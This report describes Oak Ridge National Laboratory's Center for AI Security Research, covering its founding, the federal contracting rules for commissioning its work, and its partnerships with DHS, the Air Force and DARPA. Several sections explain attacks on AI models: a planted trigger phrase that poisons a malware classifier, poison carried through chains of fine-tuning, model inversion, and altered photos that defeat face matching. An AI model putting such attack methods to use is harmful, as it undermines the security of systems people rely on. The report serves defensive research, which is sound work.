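# Federal agency partnerships of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for AI Security Research

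## What is the Center for AI Security Research, and why was it set up?

The Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research (CAISER) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee studies how people can attack, manipulate or misuse AI systems and how to prevent this. ORNL belongs to the US Department of Energy, and a contractor, UT-Battelle, manages it for the department's Office of Science.

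The laboratory was founded in 1943 during the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. According to ORNL's January 2025 article *Turning AI into something we can trust*, it is the country's largest multidisciplinary national laboratory and has worked on AI since at least 1979. It also runs Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass a quintillion calculations a second. Frontier has 37,632 graphics processors, the kind of chip that drove the rise of modern AI. This computing power matters for the center because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of it.

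ORNL launched the center in September 2023 and announced it on the 27th in *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research* (Ballard, 2023). The announcement describes the center as an expansion of an existing research initiative, AI for Science and National Security. It names two partners, the Information Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Science and Technology Directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS S&T). It does not give the center's budget, its staff size, or the amount either partner would pay.

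Edmon Begoli, a computer scientist, is the center's founding director. ORNL's *Edmon Begoli* credits him with leading national programs in veterans' health, suicide prevention and fraud prevention, and with designing the Energy Department's first platforms for computing on protected data. Amir Sadovnik, the research lead, is also a founder. ORNL's *Dr. Amir Sadovnik* lists earlier posts as an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and at Lafayette College.

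The center presumably reports to ORNL's National Security Sciences Directorate, whose head, Moe Khaleel, spoke for it in the launch announcement. At the time, Begoli also headed the Advanced Intelligent Systems section, part of the directorate's Cyber Resilience and Intelligence Division. He left that post at the end of 2023, according to his CV, ORNL's *Edmon Begoli, PhD* (2023). The CV also dates his directorship of the center from October 2020, three years before the center opened. He took over the section that month, and the CV seems to list both jobs in one entry.

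### The veterans' health project

On 9 April 2024, Begoli told the Defense Writers Group (2024), a forum for defense reporters at George Washington University, that the center began with medical research. From 2016 he was principal investigator of MVP-CHAMPION, a joint project of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Department of Energy, which used ORNL's computers to study veterans' genes and health records. The researchers looked for ways to prevent suicide and to predict the course of cancers and heart disease. ORNL's *MVP-CHAMPION* (2020) reports 22.5 million individual health records in the VA's data warehouse and 600,000 veterans enrolled in the genetic program. Begoli's CV lists $20 million from the VA for this project and a related program.

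The records were too sensitive to leave the building, but other institutions could have used the machine learning models the team was training on them. A trained model can hold traces of the records it learned from, and an attacker with access to the model can sometimes recover those records through a technique called model inversion. Begoli said that nobody could tell the team how great the danger was, so they did not export the models.

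A second question was how far the team could trust a model that someone else had trained. Begoli described good practice in medicine as downloading a model that a leading medical school had built to detect a condition, and running it on the veterans' records. The result might help decide whether a patient with prostate cancer should have surgery. The usual tests measure how often a model is right. In Begoli's example of a face recognition system, a standard test shows how well the system recognizes Edmon as Edmon, but not whether someone has deliberately trained it to mistake Edmon for Amir.

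He recalled that "maybe two or three" people were thinking about such sabotage in 2017. That is surely too few, since in the same session he said that researchers had shown the first attacks in 2014 and estimated the literature on adversarial AI at 340,000 papers. It is more defensible to say that many people were publishing attacks, but a hospital or agency with a particular model had nobody to ask about it.

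The team did not pursue the matter at the time, since its job was to protect veterans' data and health. Begoli did take up a related problem in 2019, when he, Tanmoy Bhattacharya of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Dimitri Kusnezov of the Energy Department argued in *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* that medical AI needs formal methods for measuring how uncertain its answers are. Such methods help less with sabotage than with unintentional error, because a tampered model can be wrong and confident at once. Kusnezov already knew the veterans' project because he had visited ORNL to honor its team as chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration. By 2023 he was the under secretary in charge of DHS S&T, and he endorsed the center in ORNL's announcement.

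According to Begoli, the speed at which everyone was putting AI into everything turned an old worry into a reason to set up the center. He compared it with the rush to connect systems to the internet twenty years earlier, when few people stopped to think about ransomware. Work on forming the center began in early 2023, months before President Biden's October 2023 executive order gave the Energy Department a role in testing AI. The center's laboratories are now in the same guarded facility as the veterans' data.

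### Poisoned data and deceptive inputs

The sabotage that worried Begoli is called data poisoning. An attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from so that the model fails in a way the attacker has chosen. His example was a program that screens PDF files for malware, which can hide in them as embedded scripts. Developers train the program on clean files and infected files, and it learns which features go with each. If an attacker plants the same harmless phrase in many of the clean files before training, the program learns to treat the phrase as a sign of a clean file. The attacker can then send an infected PDF containing the phrase, and the program lets it through. The program may work perfectly well on files without the phrase, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the flaw.

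The damage can spread from one model to another because developers seldom build a model from scratch. They usually refine an existing one, and others then refine the result. Begoli described chains of six or seven such steps, through which corruption in a harmless civilian model could end up in a cyber defense system. Detecting it at that stage is very hard and takes a lot of computing power. He therefore favored checks at the start, with certified sources of data, much as inspectors check food.

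Sadovnik was less inclined to restrict the data. He granted that outside data is a risk, and cited a paper showing that someone who buys expired websites can poison a language model by controlling as little as 0.01 percent of its training data. But a cyber defense model that learns only from old, trusted data soon falls behind the attackers. He preferred to screen new data for anomalies and give less reliable sources less weight in training, though he said these methods were not yet mature.

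Another kind of attack, called an evasion attack, changes the model's input rather than the model itself. ORNL's launch announcement gave the example that a few small pieces of black tape can make a stop sign unrecognizable to a vehicle's autopilot, though a human driver would still recognize it immediately. Evasion attacks work because deep neural networks, the models behind nearly all current AI, learn their own features for telling things apart. Nobody knows exactly which features they use, and small changes to the input can disrupt them. Begoli and his colleagues altered a photograph of him of the kind that border scanners check. It still looked like him, but the biometric system identified him as someone else.

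Sadovnik added that such weaknesses carry over from one model to another because developers everywhere build on largely the same designs. If he is right, what the center learns by examining one model's internals will often apply to models it cannot inspect that way.

### Functions and domains

ORNL gave the center four functions at the launch:

- to lead basic and applied research into the vulnerabilities, risks and national security threats related to AI;
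- to develop ways of testing how robust AI tools and products are;
- to produce strategic reports and scientific studies with industry and national security partners;
- to inform the public, policymakers and the national security community.

It also chose to start with cybersecurity, biometrics, geospatial intelligence (the analysis of satellite images and other data about places) and nuclear nonproliferation.

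Begoli told the reporters that he also wanted the center to examine whether AI could threaten humanity as a whole, a subject he thought was much discussed but little studied systematically. Sadovnik said in the same session that this was not the main focus.

The center's emphasis has since shifted. By March 2026 its page, ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, listed four "research pillars". Three of them develop the first two functions: security assessments of a whole AI system, from hardware and data suppliers to the people who run it; testing on supercomputers; and research into vulnerabilities. The fourth, which is new, covers TinyML, machine learning models small enough to run on a microcontroller in places with little power or connectivity. GovCIO Media's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer Approach to AI* also names security assessments and TinyML as the center's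 two key innovations. Strategic reports and public education are not among the pillars, although in January 2025 Begoli still described a good deal of public education about deepfakes.

The center's web page still lists cybersecurity, geospatial analysis and nonproliferation as domains, but autonomous systems, such as drones and robots, have replaced biometrics as the fourth. Biometrics now appears only in a list of areas where the center looks for new attacks. An agency interested in face recognition would therefore find less about it on the page than in the 2023 announcement, though the difference may not reflect a change in the center's work.

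### The case for a national laboratory

Companies build the models and universities publish most of the attacks, but Begoli described a separate role for a national laboratory. When a reporter asked him how the center differed from "Entropik", evidently a mistranscription of the AI developer Anthropic, he said that the center sits between academia, government and companies. A company wants to be sure that its product works for the customer, while university researchers care less about applications. A national laboratory does basic research too, but it also knows what the agencies it supports need. Begoli praised the company's work and envied its resources, and said that it understandably focused on whatever might hurt its profits.

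Sadovnik made a related argument about the agencies in GovCIO Media's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security*, where he described the center's aim as learning across departments and domains. A laboratory that works for several agencies can share lessons from one agency's failures with the others, which would miss them if they tested only their own tools.

In 2024 Begoli also said that nobody was looking at these problems in a truly systematic way. That was already a little unfair to the companies, which were paying people to try to break their models and comparing methods with the center at workshops. The claim is much harder to defend now. Kerravala (2026) reported in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* that in August 2026 the alliance, an industry group, issued security guidelines and open tools for protecting AI agents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology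 officer, holds that developers themselves must safeguard their models against exploitation, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, is also working on AI security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft written for NIST, classifies attacks and defenses. It covers poisoning, evasion and breaches of privacy, which were most of what Begoli's team had worried about. The draft concentrates on AI agents, and NIST (2026) is taking comments on it until 18 December 2026. It uses "SI", for superintelligence, instead of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that President Trump ordered agencies to make that change in September. In June, NIST (2026) also published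 a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. If that model of security is right, a single assessment by any laboratory will go out of date.

The gap is therefore narrower than the one Begoli described, but it has not closed. A classification and a set of guidelines are not tests, and a developer's tests of its own model are not independent. The old question about borrowed models has also become more pressing. Begoli noted in 2024 that Hugging Face, a website where anyone can post a model for others to download, held more than 500,000 of them. In *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, Tucker (2026) reported on the race to find and patch security holes.

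ORNL can offer an agency a tester with no model to sell, a very large computer, and a building already suited to data that cannot leave it. But it also has a financial interest in working with agencies. Begoli's CV lists $14.5 million from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and $20 million from the VA, and a laboratory like ORNL clearly relies partly on money from other agencies. ORNL's description of the center as "the nation's premier research center" for AI risks is best read with that in mind.

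## On what terms can another federal agency commission work from the center?

An agency that wants the center to test something has to arrange the work with the Department of Energy, which owns ORNL. Most agencies do this through a Strategic Partnership Project, in which an outside customer pays one of the department's laboratories to do work. The Department of Homeland Security has its own route. These are general rules and do not show how the center arranged any particular partnership.

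### The ordinary route

The current rules are in the Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order dated 5 August 2026. Before anyone can accept a project for a laboratory like ORNL, a federal contracting officer must make sure that the work meets four conditions, and must certify this in writing. The work:

- is consistent with the missions of the department and the laboratory, or complements them;
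- will not harm the department's own programs at the laboratory;
- will not put the laboratory in direct competition with private companies in the United States;
- will not create a harmful burden on the department's resources later.

When the center opened, an earlier order was in force, the Department of Energy's *Strategic Partnership Projects* (2018), but the conditions have hardly changed. The DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science* lists the same four conditions under the old order. It also makes the department's site office at each laboratory responsible for approving each project.

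UT-Battelle cannot certify its own projects, because the Department of Energy reserves that decision for the government. However, the contracting officer can approve a "master scope of work" in advance. UT-Battelle then decides whether a new project fits within it and reports that decision in writing. It is not public whether ORNL has such a scope for AI security, but if it does, a routine test could start much sooner.

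The ordering agency must also meet conditions of its own. The usual legal basis for one agency to buy from another is the Economy Act of 1932, now codified as *Agency agreements* (2016). The ordering agency must have the money, and the other agency must be able to supply the service or get it by contract. The head of the ordering agency must also decide that the order is in the government's best interest and that a commercial enterprise could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. This last condition differs slightly from the Department of Energy's condition on competition. If a company offered a similar test at a higher price, the order could satisfy the Economy Act but still leave the contracting officer with a question about competition.

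The agency must confirm in writing that it has complied with the Economy Act, or whatever other law it relies on, and with the federal rules on competitive purchasing. It must also state that, to the best of its knowledge, the work will not put the laboratory in direct competition with private companies. The department therefore relies partly on assurances from an agency that has already decided it wants ORNL to do the work.

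When an agency invites bids, ORNL may not compete head-to-head with other bidders, either in its own name or as part of another bidder's team. It may, however, answer a general call for research proposals if the call is for basic or applied research rather than a specific system and the agency selects proposals by merit or peer review. An agency that wants the center to evaluate a particular product would therefore normally have to approach ORNL directly.

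### What the customer pays

Under the Department of Energy's *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2026), the customer pays the full cost of the work: the direct costs, a share of the laboratory's overheads and a federal administrative charge. That charge has been 1 percent of the other costs since 1 October 2025. The overheads can include a levy for laboratory-directed research, so part of any customer's payment may fund research that the laboratory chooses for itself.

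The Department of Energy's *Reimbursable Work and Processing Interagency Agreement*, a chapter of its financial handbook, bars the department from paying for a customer's project out of its own budget unless a law provides otherwise. The department may never use another customer's money. UT-Battelle may not begin until the contracting officer has authorized the work. An agency can thus be announced as a partner without having paid for any work. The center could presumably still do research that interests that agency, but only as part of the Energy Department's own mission and at the department's expense.

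The handbook also describes a less common arrangement, in which an agency with specific legal authority transfers part of its budget to the Department of Energy. The department then chooses the projects and who carries them out. This would suit an agency that wanted to support AI security research in general, but not one that needed an answer about a particular system.

The Office of Science values outside work for the skills it builds and its help with fixed costs, but warns of a "job-shop mentality" and of layoffs if a large project suddenly ends. It watches a laboratory especially closely when outside projects approach 20 percent of the laboratory's operating budget. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* puts ORNL's federally funded research spending at $2.09 billion in fiscal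 year 2024. About 14 percent of that came from agencies other than the Department of Energy, including $73.7 million from the Department of Defense. The 14 and 20 percent figures are not strictly comparable, but ORNL seems to have some room for more outside work.

### Homeland Security's own route

Section 309 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, gives the secretary of homeland security four ways to use the Department of Energy's laboratories. The Department of Homeland Security can become a joint sponsor of a laboratory, while the Department of Energy remains the primary sponsor. It can also contract with a laboratory directly, use the ordinary route for outside customers, or use any other method the law provides.

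Homeland Security's main privilege is priority. The laboratories help ordinary customers on a "non-interference basis", meaning that the customers' projects must not hinder the Energy Department's mission. Section 309 instead allows the laboratories to do Homeland Security's work on an equal basis with their other missions. If a test for another agency needed the same researchers in the same month as an Energy Department project, the test would have to give way, but a test for Homeland Security would not automatically have to. For this reason the Office of Science regards Homeland Security's work as "technically not SPP".

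The Department of Energy's *Reimbursable Work for the Department of Homeland Security* (2026), which replaced a 2006 order, sets out the detailed rules. They build on a memorandum that the two departments signed in February 2003 and a master agreement from October 2008, so the parties do not have to negotiate the basic terms each time. A contracting officer must still approve the work, and the ban on head-to-head bidding still applies, but the officer does not have to make the four findings required for other agencies' projects. Instead, the work must fall within the laboratory's contract, comply with the law and leave no unfunded burden.

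Homeland Security also pays slightly less because it is exempt from the 1 percent charge. Under Section 309, the department's money can fund laboratory-directed research only if that research supports the department's own missions, so each agreement must estimate how much will go to laboratory-directed research.

In his endorsement of the center, Kusnezov of DHS S&T spoke of a "special partnership" between his department and the energy laboratories, according to ORNL's announcement. The phrase has a legal meaning under Section 309, which also places the office that coordinates the use of these laboratories inside his directorate. But he did not mention the law, and he was speaking about the laboratories in general, so his remark is not evidence that Homeland Security had ordered anything from the center.

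Equal status has not brought much money to Oak Ridge either. Homeland Security accounted for $8.9 million of ORNL's research spending in fiscal year 2024, less than half a percent of the federal total, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. It accounted for $101 million at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another Energy Department laboratory. These figures cover whole laboratories, so the center's share of the $8.9 million could be anywhere from none to most of it.

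### An invented request, from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency outside Homeland Security uses a face-matching system to compare an applicant's selfie with the photograph on an identity card. The agency worries that a fraudster could alter a selfie slightly and pass as someone else, and it wants the center to find out how easy this is.

The agency's staff and the center's researchers agree on a statement of work that names the system, the attacks to try and the report due at the end. The statement needs this detail because an order without specific deliverables or activities is not a valid commitment of government money. The project file also needs a title, a contact, an estimated cost and dates, which are among the items in a standard contract clause that FindLaw reproduces.

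The proposal then goes to the Department of Energy's site office. *SPP Sponsor Information*, from the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, describes this step for the institute's own proposals, which go to the same office although the institute is separate from ORNL. The contracting officer would probably decide that the work meets the mission condition, since the center exists to do this kind of test. The competition condition is harder to meet because private companies also test face-matching systems, so the agency needs a good reason for choosing ORNL. Needing a supercomputer to search millions of possible alterations might be one, but needing a plain accuracy test probably would not.

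Because the project uses photographs of people, it must also comply with the rules that protect human subjects. Under the department's rules, research on identifiable information about living people counts as human-subjects research, even if the researchers never meet them.

After approval, the department sends the agency its instructions. In 2011 guidance, Bradford of ORNL listed these as a letter, the approved statement of work and administrative instructions. The two sides now use one form for the general terms and another for the order itself. The center can start only after the contracting officer accepts the order and adds the work and the money to UT-Battelle's contract.

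Suppose the direct costs and overheads come to $1 million. This figure is also invented, because the pricing order does not give ORNL's overhead rates. The 1 percent charge adds $10,000, so the agency pays $1.01 million. Homeland Security would pay only the $1 million.

The agency normally gets a monthly bill for the costs so far. Costs may not exceed the agreed amount, so if the attacks take longer than planned, the laboratory must warn the agency early enough for it to add money or wind the project down. Under the Economy Act, any money the Energy Department has not committed by the time the agency's appropriation expires is no longer available for the project.

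Finally, the center delivers its report. The agency decides whether to fix the system, replace it or keep using it, and these rules give the center no say in that decision.

### Ownership, publication and secrecy

The August 2026 order does not settle who owns a project's results or who may publish them. The answer presumably depends on ORNL's contract with the Department of Energy and on the agreement for each project. ORNL's *Sponsored Research* page, archived in 2013, offered sponsors rights in data and access to intellectual property only in some circumstances. ORNL's *Strategic Partnership Projects Agreement No. NFE-2X-0XXXX* (2021) is a model contract for an organization that already holds a federal funding agreement and wants to bring in the laboratory, so it does not govern an order that comes directly from an agency.

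An agency may not own a tool even if it paid for the work. The pricing order provides for royalties on inventions owned by the laboratory's contractor or by the Department of Energy. Homeland Security has some extra flexibility, since section 309 lets its secretary permit laboratory directors to negotiate licenses and cooperative research agreements. The rule for equipment is clearer. The laboratory looks after it as if it belonged to the Department of Energy, and the agreement determines who keeps it.

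The department expects its laboratories to disseminate the results of its research, but its rules on classified and other controlled information also cover information from outside projects. In the face-matching example, the report would amount to instructions for defeating a system still in use, so the agency would surely want to keep most of it private. A shortage of public reports is therefore weak evidence that the center has done little for its partners.

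Classified projects need further approvals. UT-Battelle can use a master scope of work for them only if a federal security official specifically agrees. The department's director of intelligence and counterintelligence must approve intelligence projects, and a special committee must approve those in special access programs, which have tighter controls than ordinary classified work.

The center does recruit people who could work on such projects. ORNL's *AI Security Systems Architect*, an advertisement for a job designing its testing systems, requires the ability to obtain a Q clearance, the Energy Department's highest, with access to sensitive compartmented information. This is intelligence material that only specifically approved people may see. The person hired may also face random polygraph tests. ORNL posted a job with the same title in September 2026 and has since closed it.

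The clearance requirement suggests that ORNL expects at least some of the center's staff to handle intelligence material. It does not show that an intelligence agency is a customer. The advertisement does not name one, and candidates need only be able to get the clearance. The Energy Department has its own intelligence office, and the center works on nuclear nonproliferation, so the requirement could have arisen without an outside sponsor.

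### The center's own terms

ORNL publishes almost nothing about this center's own terms. The center's web page does not list sponsors, prices or agreements, or explain how to request work. ORNL's *Strategic Partnerships* says only that the laboratory tailors its agreements to the partner and the type of funding. An agency would presumably begin with the center's researchers and then deal with the laboratory's agreements office. Another ORNL job advertisement, *Manager, Strategic Partnership Agreements Group*, describes that office as responsible for the process.

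No agreement, budget line or contract record has been found for the center's work with DHS S&T or the AFRL Information Directorate. A thorough search of federal spending databases might still find one, but a separate contract may not exist, because a paying agency sends its money to the Department of Energy, which adds the work to its existing contract with UT-Battelle. Under explicit rules for Homeland Security, the laboratory's operator does not become that agency's contractor. The best evidence would be the interagency orders, which must include a statement of work and an amount.

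## What did Homeland Security, the Air Force and other agencies want, and what joint work is on record?

Without the interagency orders, the evidence on the center's partnerships consists of officials' statements, a few announcements and some news reports. The evidence is most detailed for the Air Force Research Laboratory, which has an announced project with a named aircraft. For Homeland Security and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, there are only general statements.

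### Homeland Security

In ORNL's launch announcement, Kusnezov of DHS S&T said he thought a lot about the "very real threats" from AI and expected the center to play "a critical role in helping us understand this future". He did not mention a system he wanted tested, a project or a date.

His directorate does research and testing for the whole department, supports the department's purchases and helps protect critical infrastructure. It could therefore use the center to test AI tools before the department buys them, or to study how attackers might get past the AI that guards a power grid.

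The work closest to those duties is a test in which an altered photograph made a biometric system take Begoli for someone else. Begoli told ORNL's magazine that when he flew from Charlotte to London, a scanner compared his face with his passport and he entered the United Kingdom without any human checking it. The center ran its test "in support of" what he called "our security programs". He added that human traffickers already use this trick and that someone on a terrorist watchlist could too. Homeland Security runs the American border, so it has an interest in the result. But Begoli did not say whose programs these were, and the Energy Department or another agency could have paid for the work.

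DHS S&T does not seem to have published anything about testing AI that mentions the center. *AI Red Teaming*, from the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats red teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) as one part of AI testing, and AI testing as a branch of ordinary software testing. It credits NIST with developing the broader approach. Begoli, by contrast, said at the launch that the center was defining a new field of research. If CISA is right, Homeland Security can get much of what it needs by extending its existing methods, and the case for a specialized center is weaker. But CISA does not speak for DHS S&T, and Kusnezov evidently thought there was something new to understand.

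Later reports repeat that Homeland Security is a partner without naming a joint project. The Washington Times (2024) mentioned the partnership in April 2024, perhaps relying on the launch announcement. Published figures don't show whether any of the department's modest research spending at ORNL went to the center.

### The 2023 executive order

In April 2024 a reporter asked Begoli what the center was doing under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that the order named the Energy Department, Homeland Security and a few other agencies, and that the laboratory was supporting other agencies with its expertise, especially in experiments and testing. He did not say which agencies had asked for help, or that anyone had assigned the center a task from the order. His answer is decent evidence that the center was helping agencies, but it gives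 little reason to think the order was the cause.

He said the team begins with published attacks, many of which only half work because somebody may have needed a dissertation. The researchers try to reproduce each attack and turn the ones that work into experiments they can run against an agency's model. Begoli preferred to call this "AI vulnerability research" because "red teaming" is a looser term borrowed from cybersecurity. Sadovnik said agencies can give the center an algorithm to see how it performs under attack, since somebody will certainly attack it in national security use.

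Sadovnik thought AI red teaming was not very mature, and that much of it amounted to hiring people to try to break a model. He wanted to use algorithms to search for weaknesses, and also to look inside the model. Begoli warned against concentrating on language models, because a new kind of AI might replace them within a year or two and the tests would then have to change.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal testing program the reporter had asked about, but there is no sign that it ended any of the center's partnerships. The center had opened before the order was issued, and it still described Homeland Security as a partner five months after the revocation.

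The policy that followed may even suit the center better. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, shifts the emphasis from AI safety, such as aligning a model with human values, to protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It directs the Treasury, together with the Defense Department and Homeland Security, to secure the deployment of the most advanced models, in consultation with NIST and other agencies. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gave the secretary of war 30 days to prioritize the cyber defense of the department's information systems. The departments that oversee the center's first two partners therefore have more reason to want AI security work than they had in 2023, though they do not have to get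 it from Oak Ridge.

### The Air Force Research Laboratory

Col. Fred Garcia, then director of the AFRL Information Directorate, said in the launch announcement that the center gave hope that "the back door is being guarded" while the world rushed to adopt AI. He also said he was excited to be part of a "new research venture with ORNL". This is a slightly stronger commitment than Kusnezov's because it describes the directorate as taking part, but Garcia did not name a project either.

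A project followed on 29 May 2024, at a regional summit in Nashville. ORNL and Vanderbilt University announced a partnership on AI assurance, meaning evidence from tests and analysis that an AI system will work as required in its intended use. Vanderbilt University's *Tennessee institutions partner to develop dependable AI for national security applications* (2024) gives three aims:

- to ensure that AI-enabled systems for national security work in the most challenging and contested environments;
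- to test the resilience and performance of AI tools at large scale, in conditions like those of real missions;
- to give decision-makers enough confidence to adopt AI quickly.

Ryan Luley, who represented the Air Force on stage, summed up the goals as "robust, resilient, reliable, and secure". The third aim is in slight tension with these goals, because honest testing will sometimes show that a system is not ready, which should then reduce confidence and slow adoption.

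It is not entirely clear whether the Air Force was a party to this partnership or its intended customer. Ballard (2024) reported in *ORNL, Vanderbilt partnering with U.S. Air Force Research Lab* that all three organizations announced the collaboration. But Vanderbilt described a partnership between two institutions and included a supporting statement from Mark Linderman, chief scientist of the AFRL Information Directorate. Linderman said the work would help the Air Force "confidently field autonomous vehicles", which makes the Air Force sound like a future user. A full party might be expected to contribute money, data or time on an aircraft, while a future user may have promised nothing. Neither account mentions a sum, a contract or an end date.

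The two institutions' contributions are clearer. ORNL would bring its supercomputers and its experience in AI security. Its director, Stephen Streiffer, said the lab could "train, test, analyze and harden AI models using massive datasets", and according to the announcement, the center leads this research at ORNL. Vanderbilt would bring its Institute for Software Integrated Systems, which studies cars, aircraft and other machines controlled by software that learns. These contributions complement each other because a supercomputer can find thousands of images that confuse a vision model, but someone also has to work out whether the confusion would make an aircraft turn the wrong way or whether another sensor would correct the error.

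### The X-62A VISTA

The partnership first focused on helping the Air Force make full use of autonomous vehicles such as the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that AI can fly. Earlier that month, the aircraft had taken Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall through simulated threats and combat maneuvers without human intervention.

That flight and the ones before it came out of Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA program, and not out of the center's work. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) described the program four weeks before the Nashville announcement. The program's teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In 2023 they flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16 in the first dogfights between an AI and a human pilot, with the aircraft passing within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.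 Kohler's list of the program's government, university and industry partners includes neither ORNL nor Vanderbilt.

The Air Force Research Laboratory is on that list. Its office for strategic planning and experimentation, not its Information Directorate, put millions of dollars into modifying the aircraft. The money went to the aircraft and its test environment rather than to research at Oak Ridge.

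Kohler's account shows why the Air Force might want the center's help. Machine learning had long been barred from flight-critical systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. To address this, the X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch off the AI, though they never had to during the dogfights. With nobody on board, the Air Force would need another reason to trust the software. Twenty-one flights are too few to provide one, especially since, as far as is known, nobody was trying to deceive the AI's sensors during them.

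### Continuous Authorization to Operate

Vanderbilt and ORNL also promised evidence that would help Air Force systems meet the Defense Department's requirements for "Continuous Authorization to Operate". Normally the department lets a computer system run only after a senior official has reviewed its security and accepted the remaining risk. This authorization usually expires within three years, and a major change to the system can require another review. Under a continuous authorization, the official also approves how a team builds and monitors its software, so the team can release new versions without waiting for a review each time. The team must monitor the system's security constantly, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and control where its software comes from.

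For example, if engineers retrained an aircraft's vision model every month, each new version might have to wait for a review under the ordinary rules. Under a continuous authorization, it could go into service as soon as it passed an agreed set of tests. Choosing those tests is difficult because retraining, unlike a change to ordinary code, alters a model in ways that nobody can read, and last month's result may not hold for this month's version. One plausible answer is to run a large set of automated attacks on every version, which is the kind of work the center does.

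Even then, the authorization would cover only cybersecurity. The Air Force decides separately whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

No published result of the partnership has come to light. In April 2025, Vanderbilt's page of news about the center, *Center For Artificial Intelligence Security Research* (2024), listed only the original announcement. The partnership may have produced more, since universities don't label every article carefully and the Air Force might well restrict a report on how to fool its aircraft. But after more than two years, one might have expected at least an unclassified methods paper that mentions the partnership.

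### DARPA

In June 2025, Begoli spoke to a reporter at the AI+ Expo, a technology fair in Washington. According to GovCIO Media's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, the center was working with Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA to spread its testing tools across government. DARPA had not been among the partners at the launch. Begoli wanted the tools to speed up security assessments, which he said take people many months, while an agency may need to deploy its system in one month.

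The sentence about the three agencies is the reporter's own wording, though it presumably reflects what Begoli said. It does not name a DARPA program or make clear whether DARPA was paying for the tools, trying them out or helping to bring them to other agencies. ORNL's account of the expo describes Sadovnik demonstrating the center's tools but does not mention DARPA. ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, about one of those tools, names no partner agency.

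Air Combat Evolution is unlikely to be the missing program, given its list of partners. AI Forge is a closer match by subject, but Begoli probably wasn't talking about it either, because it carries out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, a month after his interview. DARPA (2026) describes AI Forge as research into how AI models work, how to control them and how to make them withstand deliberate attacks, which is the center's specialty. The center could have joined AI Forge later, but nothing public connects the two.

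The center was also less visible at the following year's expo. ORNL (2026) described the laboratory's presentations there without mentioning the center and focused mostly on the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's plan to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The omission may reflect only what the laboratory chose to show that year.

### Intelligence agencies and the federal taskforce

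No public source ties a particular intelligence agency to the center, though people sometimes describe it as a partner of the intelligence agencies. That description is plausible, given the center's subject and the clearances it asks of some staff, but the launch announcement refers only to "national security partners."

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, is the obvious candidate for a partnership. It set up its own AI Security Center in 2023, which The Washington Times presented as a separate effort. Its role in testing has since grown. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key part in the government's new voluntary program for testing companies' models. The NSA could become a customer for the Oak Ridge center's tools or a competitor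 with better access to the models, but neither would make it a partner.

The NSA and ORNL have one formal link, through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, formed in November 2024. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ORNL among the taskforce's ten national laboratories. The NSA, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health are also members. The members agreed to develop ways of evaluating AI together and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

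The list does not include the center by name. ORNL may well send the center's researchers, since AI security is their job, but it could also send some of its many nuclear scientists, because the taskforce also covers nuclear and radiological dangers. Membership also does not make any two of the agencies partners in a separate project.

TRAINS has continued under the new administration. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the taskforce was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Developers often give the renamed institute versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST (2026) explained that month, and evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. If staff from ORNL's center take part, they can examine models that ORNL could not otherwise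 obtain.

No one lists the Navy as a partner, but its information warfare command funded AI security research at ORNL before the center opened, according to a note in *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021).

### Does the center work on battlefield AI?

In April 2024, a reporter asked Begoli about the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. "We don't deal with those kinds of things in the energy lab," he replied, meaning "targeting and battlefield and all that". Seven weeks later, ORNL announced its work on a fighter aircraft in a statement that began with AI's uses on the battlefield. The center's web page now lists "real-time battlefield assessments" under geospatial work, and autonomy in contested environments under work on drones and vehicles.

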